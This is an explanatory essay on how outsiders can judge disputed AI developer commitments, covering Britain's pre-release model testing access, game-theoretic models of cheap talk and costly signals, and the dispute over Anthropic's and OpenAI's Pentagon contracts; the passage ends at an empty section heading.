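# Establishing what AI developers have committed to when the terms are disputed

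## What can be in dispute when two sides describe an AI commitment differently?

Companies that develop advanced AI regularly tell others what they will and will not do with it. They sign contracts with customers, publish safety frameworks (documents that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards), join pledges to governments, and make promises in speeches. Each of these is a commitment, whatever its legal form. Many are voluntary pledges, which a developer has no legal duty to make and which usually state no penalty for breaking them. The developer and the other party often describe the same commitment differently, and people who want to know who is right rarely have the document.

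One such disagreement, ongoing in Britain since 2023, is about whether leading developers promised to let the UK government test their models before releasing them.

### Pre-release access in Britain

In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to give his government access to new models before release. About three weeks later he told a conference that they had committed to "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the phrase meant. The government then asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network and the companies'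 most valuable asset, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request once it became clear that they could run their tests through a chat interface. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed to enter no classified information.

Sunak (2023) made the larger claim on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, he announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had. Six days later his summit representative, Matt Clifford, gave MPs a more specific version (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said nine companies had agreed to work with governments on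 testing for the most extreme risks before releasing their next generation of models, which he expected in 2024. When an MP asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, Clifford referred her to the published statement from the summit's second day, which he said showed that they had agreed to provide access consistent with that testing.

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a public, unsigned chair's statement, which is Britain's own record of what a session concluded. It describes the companies as participants who "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. It states plainly that models should be evaluated before and after deployment. But it makes governments responsible for ensuring that outside evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other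 governments "as appropriate". It does not use the word "access", and no company undertakes in it to hand over a model.

The companies' public statements were closer to this text than to Clifford's account of it. The UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a press release from the same day, includes statements from two chief executives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see Britain launch its AI Safety Institute, the new body that would do the testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the institute and looked forward to "partnering closely". Neither promised the institute any models, but neither contradicted Sunak, whose phrase "historic agreement" appears earlier in the same release.

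The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, did get access to some models. techUK, a trade association, noted in its summary of the institute's February 2024 progress report that pre-deployment testing had begun. That spring, though, the press reported that only Google DeepMind had granted pre-release access and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, and TIME counted at least three that it had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

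Access became uncertain again in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave a likely reason. Citing the Telegraph, it reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and had since withdrawn the request.

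### Four questions

Whether anyone broke a promise depends on what text the parties agreed to, what it means, whether it binds them, and whether they complied with it. Each question needs different evidence, so arguing about all four at once, as people tend to do, is a mistake.

To establish the text, an outsider needs the document, preferably the version the parties signed. The British case has at least three candidates: the phrase from June 2023, which covers three companies; the chair's statement from November, which covers nine (if Google and Google DeepMind count as one); and the access agreements, which Clifford described as "very complex documents" still under negotiation with three leading developers. Only the first two were public, and accounts of the deal switched between all three. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024),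 its final report on the subject, described the nine-company agreement in Clifford's words, with a footnote to the chair's statement, where those words do not appear. The MPs wrote of a "reported agreement" when they asked the government to name any company that had refused. In the committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, dropped the word "reported" and said that the summit had resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute.

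Two sides can know the exact wording of a commitment and still disagree about what it means. Everyone knew the phrase "early or priority access", but the government took it as a basis for requesting model weights, which the companies had no intention of giving. The useful evidence of meaning is the negotiating record (drafts, minutes and letters) and how the parties behaved afterwards. Here, their behaviour suggests that the phrase meant access through an interface, on machines the companies controlled.

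The chair's statement is harder to interpret. A Californian company whose model the US government had tested could argue that it had done everything the text describes, since the text leaves evaluations to the country where the developer works. But the text also gives the British institute the task of being ready to assess the models due in 2024, which it could hardly do before release without the companies' cooperation. The phrase "next generation" is also ambiguous. If it meant the models of 2024, as Clifford's evidence suggests, the statement had stopped applying long before the refusals of September 2026, but it covered those refusals if the phrase meant each new generation in turn.

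Whether a commitment is binding is a legal question, and the evidence is signatures, statutes, and whether anyone can sue or impose a fine. Clifford said the summit agreement was "non-binding" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. The position has changed little since. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of the government's reply to the committee, ministers promised binding requirements for the few companies that build the most powerful systems, and a statutory footing for the institute. Yet in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described the institute as "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A month later Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance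 Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that the institute had no legal power to make companies share models and relied on their goodwill. An outsider cannot tell from any of this whether the companies did what they said, because a company may keep or break a promise that no court would enforce.

To check whether the developers kept the commitment, one would want to compare their releases with the institute's tests, including the date and kind of access for each. The committee asked for roughly this information in 2024, along with the reasons for any refusal, but ministers have not been willing to supply it. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. The responsible minister replied in writing that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters, for commercial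 and security reasons (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). An earlier answer put the total number of models tested at over 30 (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), but that figure combines tests before and after release, so it is nearly useless for checking the commitment. Even a complete list would not show whether a company submitted a model to honour a promise or as a favour to the government.

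On the public evidence, it is fairly safe to say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Britain some kind of early access in 2023. The claim that all nine companies at Bletchley did so is much weaker, because it rests on descriptions by ministers and their representative that the one published text does not support.

### The forms a commitment takes

Some of this confusion comes from treating different kinds of document as if they were alike. They differ in who controls the words.

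| Form | Who writes it | Who holds the text | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | Both parties, usually through lawyers | The parties, unless one of them publishes it or a court case brings it out | Both parties together, unless the contract lets one of them vary it |
| Published safety framework | The developer | Everyone, though old versions can be hard to find | The developer alone |
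| Joint pledge to a government | Officials and companies, with the government often holding the pen | Everyone, if the government publishes it | The participants together; any of them can walk away |
| Statement by an executive | The executive or the press office | Whoever recorded it | The speaker, by saying something else later |
| Duty in a statute | The legislature, with regulators filling in details | Everyone | The legislature; courts decide what it means |

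A draft of a contract, or a company's summary of it, can differ from the executed contract, the final text that the parties signed, in the clause under dispute. This difficulty also arises with OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Safety frameworks are the easiest documents to obtain. Seven developers published their safety policies shortly before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, at the British government's request.

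Joint pledges vary in how specific they are. Seven companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. As the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed out, where those commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones more powerful overall than the company's current best, a limit that a headline could easily omit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026 is a similar pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers accepted eight written commitments, which gave critics a firmer basis for complaint than the Bletchley statement had. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. The lawmakers could point to a promise to "publicly report" on capabilities and risks, so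 the argument could begin with what the words meant and whether the company had complied. The government had only modest leverage. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from a few weeks earlier, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) did little more than express an expectation that signatories would "stand by their agreements".

Statutes are the only form in the table that a developer cannot decline. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Fines for breaching the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies still help to draw up the codes of practice that turn those duties into concrete steps.

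### Who is outside, and what they can see

An outsider is anyone who does not have the text and was not present when the parties made the deal. Many people fit this definition, and some know more about the deal than others.

Journalists can rely on sources, as TIME did when it learned of the Gemini Ultra test from three people with knowledge of it. Neither the company nor the government had announced the test. But readers cannot check an anonymous source, and the source may know only one side's version. Researchers work mostly from published safety frameworks, test results, and the documentation that companies release with each model. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the institute's early tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that documentation. The institute often withholds its results and information about whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

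Employees without access to the contract may know the release schedule, and so whether there was time for outside testing, but they normally learn the terms from internal announcements. Customers see their own agreements and the public usage policies. Investors get financial disclosures, which cover a commitment only if it seems likely to affect the company's value. Legislators seem better placed because they can question ministers on the record. In the British case, they obtained Clifford's description of the deal and his admission that it bound nobody that way, but the committee had to rely on newspapers to learn who had granted access.

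### Honest differences and useful ones

The conflicting accounts in the British record can be explained without assuming that anyone lied. Clifford described the summit agreement as a continuation of work from the summer, and an official who had spent months on the access negotiations could easily hear "collaborate on testing" as a reference to them. A company such as Meta, which was at Bletchley but not among the three at the Downing Street meeting, had no such history and could read the same words as a general expression of support. When two sides agree on a phrase first and leave the details for later, as they did in June 2023, they are almost certain to interpret it differently. Accounts also diverge because each retelling, from statement to speech to press release, drops a qualifier or two without anyone meaning to deceive.

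Both sides also had something to gain. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained why the government planned no AI bill. She said that a law takes about a year, that the next models were due within six months, and that ministers had already secured a "landmark agreement" on pre-deployment testing. The firmer that agreement sounded, the stronger her case for waiting was. The companies got a friendly association with a new public body and no new law, in exchange for a text that committed them to very little, so they had no reason to correct what the prime minister said in his press release.

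These incentives also affect what goes unsaid. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the developers, which is hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". A government in that position will be slow to name a company that refuses, so the lack of official complaints is poor evidence that everyone complied. Clifford's concession that the companies could walk away deserves more weight than most of what ministers said about the deal, because it made his own side's achievement look smaller.

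## When does a developer's promise tell outsiders anything?

Clifford's admission was believable because making it did him no good. Developers, by contrast, benefit when people believe most of what they say about safety, whether or not it is true. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds no one, and the receiver cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk from an interested party can still carry information, but only in a coarse form, which gets coarser as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge.

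### A worked example of cheap talk

In their model, a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on it. Here the sender is a developer that knows the strength of its safeguards, *t*, which ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent). The receivers are outsiders who at first consider every value of *t* equally likely. The developer sends them a message, and they choose a level of trust, *y*, without ever seeing *t*.

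Outsiders want their trust, *y*, to match the true strength of the developer's safeguards, *t*, so their loss is (*y* − *t*)². Their best response to any message is to set *y* equal to the strength they expect after hearing it. The developer wants slightly more trust than it deserves, so its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. Everyone knows the bias, which is 0.05 here. The developer still wants more trust when its safeguards are better, and it does not want customers to rely on them for jobs they cannot do.

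The developer cannot credibly report exact numbers to outsiders. If outsiders believed every number, a developer with safeguards of 0.40 would report 0.45. Outsiders would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would add another 0.05, and so on until outsiders could learn nothing from the numbers.

Broad categories can work, because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the developer can only say "weak", "fair" or "strong", and each word covers a band of true strengths. Outsiders who hear a word set their trust at the middle of its band. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so a developer exactly on the boundary between two bands must be indifferent between the two words. Otherwise, developers just to one side of the boundary would switch words. The boundary developer is indifferent when the trust it wants, which is *b* above the boundary,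 lies halfway between the midpoints of the two bands. Each band must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider in this example. Three bands with widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 must add up to 1, so *w* is 2/15.

| Message | True strength | Width of band | Resulting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0 to 2/15 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Fair" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| "Strong" | 7/15 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

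The boundaries are correct because, at each one, the developer does equally well with either adjacent message. At 2/15, or 0.133, it would like trust of 0.183. "Weak" gives it 0.117 too little and "fair" gives it 0.117 too much. At 7/15, or 0.467, it would like 0.517. "Fair" gives it 0.217 too little and "strong" gives it 0.217 too much. A fourth message is impossible because, even if the lowest band had no width, the other three would need widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole range.

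The most flattering message is also the vaguest. "Strong" covers more than half the range, so a developer at 0.47 and one at 0.99 use the same word, while "weak" indicates the true value fairly precisely. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model explains that if the bands were equally wide, a developer on the boundary would always choose the higher word. Widening the upper band raises the trust it brings, until claiming it would bring more trust than that developer wants.

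Even three coarse messages are useful. With no message, outsiders would set trust at 0.5 and their average squared error would be 0.083. With three messages, the error falls to 0.016. In both cases average trust equals average strength, so the developer's wish to look better than it is gains it nothing over the long run and only reduces how much outsiders learn. The developer would do better if it could prove its exact strength, so even a self-interested developer has some reason to want its claims checked.

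As the bias grows, the vocabulary shrinks. At 0.1 only two messages survive, with the cut at 0.3. At 0.25 the upper of two bands would have to be a full 1 wider than the lower, which leaves no room for the lower one. Every developer would then say "strong" and outsiders would ignore it. The same is true at any larger bias. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such bands exist, and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

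Nobody can measure a real developer's bias precisely, but outsiders can often tell when it is large. A company gains more than usual from being believed when it is closing a funding round or trying to stop a bill. The same applies to governments. When Donelan called the Bletchley agreement a landmark, she was using it to justify not legislating, which was a good reason to discount the word.

### When a costless promise is credible

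A promise concerns what a developer will do later, unlike a claim about how strong its safeguards are now. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, proposed two tests for statements about intentions. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to do what it said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. They thought a message that passes both tests highly credible, even though sending it does not in itself make the speaker better or worse off. Their example is a woman who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to. She wants to eat with him, so she has no reason to mislead him, and if he believes her and goes there, she has an incentive to go too.

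Some promises by developers are informative because the developer has reason to keep them and no reason to make them falsely. Suppose a company tells a government testing team that it will deliver a model on 1 March, because it wants the results before launch. If the team books staff for March, the company has good reason to deliver then. If the company were planning to deliver in April, it would not want the team ready a month early, so it would have no reason to say March.

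A promise to keep expensive safeguards in place when competitors drop theirs is much less credible. The company wants regulators to believe the promise whatever it plans to do, so the promise is not self-signalling. Being believed also gives the company no reason to bear the expense once competitors drop their safeguards, so the promise is not self-committing either. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma over effort in a joint project. Each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so neither can persuade the other to work hard.

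Economists have disagreed about an intermediate case. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it and hunts stag too, the speaker gets 9 by keeping his word and only 8 by breaking it. But Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that it is not self-signalling. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since that raises his own catch from 7 to 8. He would say the same words either way, so on Aumann's view the other hunter learns nothing from them. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this objection but suspected that talking would still do a lot to help the hunters coordinate.

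How much outsiders can learn from a promise depends largely on the developers' incentives. Suppose two companies each promise to delay a release for outside testing if the other does. If each would most like both to wait, they are in a stag hunt and the promises may help, though Aumann's objection still applies because a company planning to release early also wants its rival to wait, and so has reason to make the same promise. If each would most like to release early while the other waits, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and the promises are close to worthless. Outsiders can form a view on which case applies from what an early release is worth, without seeing any private document.

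There is also some evidence that people are more honest than these models assume. Farrell and Rabin cited bargaining experiments in which people with private information gained more from trading than should be possible in theory, and took this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. They also cited studies in which players with moderate stakes behaved as if they wanted to cooperate when others did. Relying on that would be optimistic when billions of dollars are at stake.

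### Speaking to two audiences

A developer's claim about a new model usually reaches investors, regulators, customers and rivals at once, and they will respond to it differently. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how the presence of one audience affects what a speaker can credibly tell another.

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is powerful or ordinary. Either way, the developer wants investors to think the model is powerful and a regulator to think it is ordinary. The table shows, in made-up units, what the developer gains from each audience believing the truth rather than the opposite.

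| | Investors | Regulator | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is powerful | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The model is ordinary | −1 | +3 | +2 |

A developer's claim about its model is credible only if the developer does better by telling the truth both when the model is ordinary and when it is powerful. In private, the developer would tell investors that an ordinary model is powerful and tell the regulator that a powerful model is ordinary, so neither should believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing, so a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other. Here the harm outweighs the gain in both cases, so the developer does better by being honest. Farrell and Gibbons called this mutual discipline. Discipline can also be one-sided, when a strong reason to be honest with one audience outweighs a weak reason to deceive the other.

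A second audience can also make a developer less honest with the first. Suppose the developer has found a way around its own safeguards. Telling a government testing team is worth +2, because the team can help to fix the flaw, but telling the public is worth −5, because attackers would learn of it too. A public statement reaches both audiences, for a total of −3, so the developer will be candid in private and evasive in public. Farrell and Gibbons called this subversion. It is one legitimate reason for confidential testing, and it means that the British institute may know a good deal that has not been stated publicly.

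When a developer gives the government and the public different accounts, neither is automatically better. Separate accounts lose any discipline that a joint statement would have imposed, because each has to suit only the people who hear it. But speaking privately may also let the developer tell the government something true that would be too damaging to publish. Outsiders therefore need to work out which audience the developer could be honest with without doing itself too much harm. If the company expects its private briefing to become public, it has to write it for both audiences.

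A developer's promise tells outsiders more if one audience already knows the truth, as the Pentagon did when OpenAI published excerpts from a contract they both held. But this helps only if that audience has some reason to object to an error, and the companies at Bletchley had no such reason.

A speaker may prefer that nobody learns anything. Farrell and Gibbons described a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay only while she thinks she has a chance. A clear statement would lose one of them, so the boss says nothing and both stay. Similarly, an ambiguous promise on testing can serve a developer better than either clear version would, if ministers take it as a reason not to legislate and investors take it as leaving the release schedule alone.

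These results come from a model with only two states of the world. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the speaker three possible types and found cases in which private talk with the audiences works but no public statement is credible, which cannot happen in the two-state model. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the situation in a laboratory experiment and found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between the speaker and the first audience. The direction of the effect depends on the case, but it is a mistake to read a public statement as if it had only one intended reader.

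### Making a promise expensive

A developer that means what it says can try to prove it with a costly signal, an act or promise that would do too much harm to a developer that did not mean it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal that state leaders can send. Leaders sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, typically committing themselves in front of voters.

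Suppose that being trusted is worth $10 million to a developer that will keep its promise, but only $6 million to one that will break it, because the trust won't last. Only the first would spend $8 million on a testing laboratory to signal that it is honest. An $8 million bond that a developer forfeits if it breaks its promise would separate the two equally well, provided that a breach always comes to light, and would cost the honest developer nothing. In Fearon's model, leaders likewise do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A company that ties its hands loses the freedom to drop a promise that turns out to be foolish.

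In Fearon's model nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged that real leaders do not always fit this pattern. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered one explanation. Mobilising troops acts as both kinds of signal, because it costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war. In a model that allows for this, bluffing becomes possible again. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of signal. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due later, such as the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, high-cost signals of all four kinds improved credibility. Low-cost signals did no better than free ones, except where the cost was reducible.

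*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these four categories to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as tying hands and investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. Sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres are installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost. The study covers military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and how companies release language models. Its discussion of language models includes Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable model. The study treats this as an installment cost because Anthropic could not recover what it lost through the delay.

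The categories are useful, but they do not show whether a given signal was costly enough. CSET defined a costly signal as one whose sender suffers political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. The 2023 promises to Britain were public, but they hardly meet this definition, because Clifford said the companies could walk away and nobody had set a penalty for doing so. CSET also warned that companies may see these losses differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

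A more recent case is harder to judge. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided not to release the model to the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave access to selected technology partners instead. Forgoing general sales of its most capable model may have been expensive, but to judge that, an outsider would need to know what those sales would have been worth, what the partners paid, and how much the company gained from the publicity. If a developer with no particular concern for safety would have done the same for commercial reasons, the decision is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Partners with access could, however, test some of the system card's claims.

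### When does a penalty deter?

Fearon's signals were mostly threats, which an opponent can challenge to see what happens. A safety promise is closer to reassurance, which Yoder (2026) describes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* as a state's attempt to show that its goals are compatible with another's. Someone who doubts a reassurance has to find out whether the other side is keeping it, and may never succeed. A penalty for breaking a promise therefore makes the promise credible only to the extent that somebody is likely to impose it.

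For a company that cares only about expected profit, the condition is simple:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

If the chance of detection is 0.2 and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000, which deters only gains below that amount. To deter a gain of $5 million at the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter that gain even if detection were certain.

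"Detection" here must include every step needed to penalize the company. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone notices the breach, a 50% chance that the text is clear enough to establish it, and an 80% chance that whoever can impose the penalty does so. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of a penalty. Vague wording therefore weakens a penalty as much as poor monitoring does, and a company that expects to be tempted to break its commitment has a reason to prefer vague wording.

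False accusations also weaken deterrence. If a company that keeps its promise still has a 5% chance of being successfully accused of breaking it, keeping the promise reduces its risk of a penalty only from 20% to 5%. The same $1 million penalty then deters the company only if it would gain less than $150,000 by breaking the promise. Judging compliance carefully therefore matters for deterrence as well as for fairness. Besides statutory fines, penalties include lost contracts and the departure of senior staff, though these are harder for outsiders to estimate.

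### What silence reveals

A company could publish checkable facts about a commitment, such as a contract or the date on which it gave a model to testers. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Grossman and Milgrom argue that readers should take silence as bad news.

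Suppose each developer has a test score between 0 and 1, anyone can verify a published score, and every developer wants as much trust as it can get. If readers assumed that silent developers averaged 0.5, every developer above 0.5 would publish. Those still silent would then average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too, and the process would repeat. Eventually only the worst developer would have no reason to publish, so readers should assume that any silent developer has a score near zero.

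This works only if publishing has no downside for the developer. Suppose it reveals something to competitors or takes up lawyers' time, and this burden is equivalent to losing 0.1 in trust. Developers below 0.2 then stay silent, and they average 0.1. If the burden is 0.3, everyone below 0.6 stays silent, and outsiders can infer much less about any one of them from its silence. At 0.5, nobody publishes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects the burden of transparency to grow for AI companies, and predicted that voluntary information-sharing with the US government would probably prove insufficient as it does.

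The inference also weakens when readers are unsure whether the developer has anything to publish. If there is an even chance that it never ran the test, trust in a silent developer should fall only from 0.5 to about 0.41. The figure is the same if the developer certainly ran the test but there is an even chance that a secrecy rule forbids it to publish. If such a rule is known to bind every developer, silence is not evidence either way. British ministers gave commercial and security reasons for refusing to say which companies had provided early access. They would presumably have given the same answer if all four companies in the question had cooperated fully, so their refusal is weak evidence against any of them.

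How much a company's silence tells outsiders also depends on what others in the industry disclose. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, describes public disclosure about the science and common practices of AI development as minimal. When hardly anyone publishes, one company's silence is unremarkable. Silence is more telling when competitors have published the same fact, the company clearly has it, and no rule or security concern prevents disclosure. Even then, the argument covers only facts that already exist, because no company can publish proof of what it will do in the future.

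### Reputation, and companies that disagree with themselves

The most important thing these models leave out is probably the future. Farrell and Gibbons set aside reputation, which might make a speaker honest against its short-term interest. Suppose that good standing with a government is worth $100,000 a year to a developer, and that the developer values each year at 80% of the one before. All the future years are then worth $400,000 today, so the developer would not give them up for a one-off gain of $300,000 if it were sure to be caught. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected loss is only $80,000, and the developer would do better by breaking the promise.

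The value of a reputation also depends on the company's patience. A company that thinks the next model will decide the whole competition might value each year half as much as the year before, which would make its future standing worth $100,000, a quarter of the earlier figure. The government must also be willing to withdraw its good opinion, which is doubtful when it relies on the company's goodwill for access, as the British institute does. Farrell and Rabin noted that a proposal to cooperate can become self-signalling in repeated dealings if the party that defects ends up sufficiently worse off than if it had never cooperated. A developer that expected only to be regarded with the same suspicion as before its promise would have little to fear from breaking it.

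The models also treat the developer as one person with one set of preferences. In a real company, a policy team may write a promise that a product team later finds inconvenient, and the chief executive who made it may have left by then. Even a sincere promise from the policy team can therefore be a poor guide to what the company will do. The MIT lecturer mentioned a version of the cheap talk model in which the receiver does not know the sender's bias. That seems closer to the position of an outsider reading a company blog post, who cannot tell which department got its way on the wording.

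Internal disagreement helps outsiders in one way, because employees who lost the argument may talk, making a broken promise more likely to be detected. But a penalty on the company may not deter a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. Before relying on a promise, it helps to know whether the people who made it control the decision it concerns, and whether they still will when the promise becomes hard to keep.

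## How can outsiders find out what OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, moved to cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the deal included the limits Anthropic had wanted. Neither party has published the contract. Outsiders have had to rely on excerpts that OpenAI selected, emails that came out in a lawsuit, and several hundred pages of records that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

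### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

The lawsuit is the best source on the failed talks. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed, though no trial tested them. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the department used its model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop those two.

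The demand soon became general policy. A January memo from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* by the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026). On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic to accept by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use emergency powers to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

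*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for refusing. Amodei wrote that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable to run weapons with no human involved. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk. The Pentagon offered compromise wording, but Anthropic said it came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

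The Pentagon described the same talks as an attempt by Anthropic to control the military. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei outraged Michael in early December with his answer to a hypothetical question about using Anthropic's models against incoming missiles. In a later court declaration, Michael traced the "approval role" to a meeting on 4 December, where he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line.

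The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policies. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, said in a declaration that it had offered wording that disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The two accounts could still describe the same offer. Anthropic may have meant that it would be flexible in an emergency, and the Pentagon may have understood this to mean that it would have to ask Anthropic's permission.

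The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) summarises emails between Amodei and Michael that were released in court. Much of their argument was about wording. Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable". Amodei pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so "all lawful uses" would permit it too. He also objected that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

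Talks continued after Hegseth had carried out his threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The one change he still required, apparently in the section on bulk collection, was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". This could have a large effect, because a use is arguably "in accordance with" a law that simply doesn't forbid it, but is "permitted under" a law only if the law authorises it.

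The email also helps resolve a smaller dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei publicly said the two sides had been having productive conversations for several days, and that Michael replied that there was no active negotiation. Amodei was right about the preceding days, but Michael's statement may still have been true on the day he made it.

Judge Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful, and in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Neither court decided what terms an AI contract should contain. But the litigation made much of the negotiating record public, so outsiders arguably know more about the contract Anthropic did not sign than about OpenAI's contract.

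### What OpenAI published

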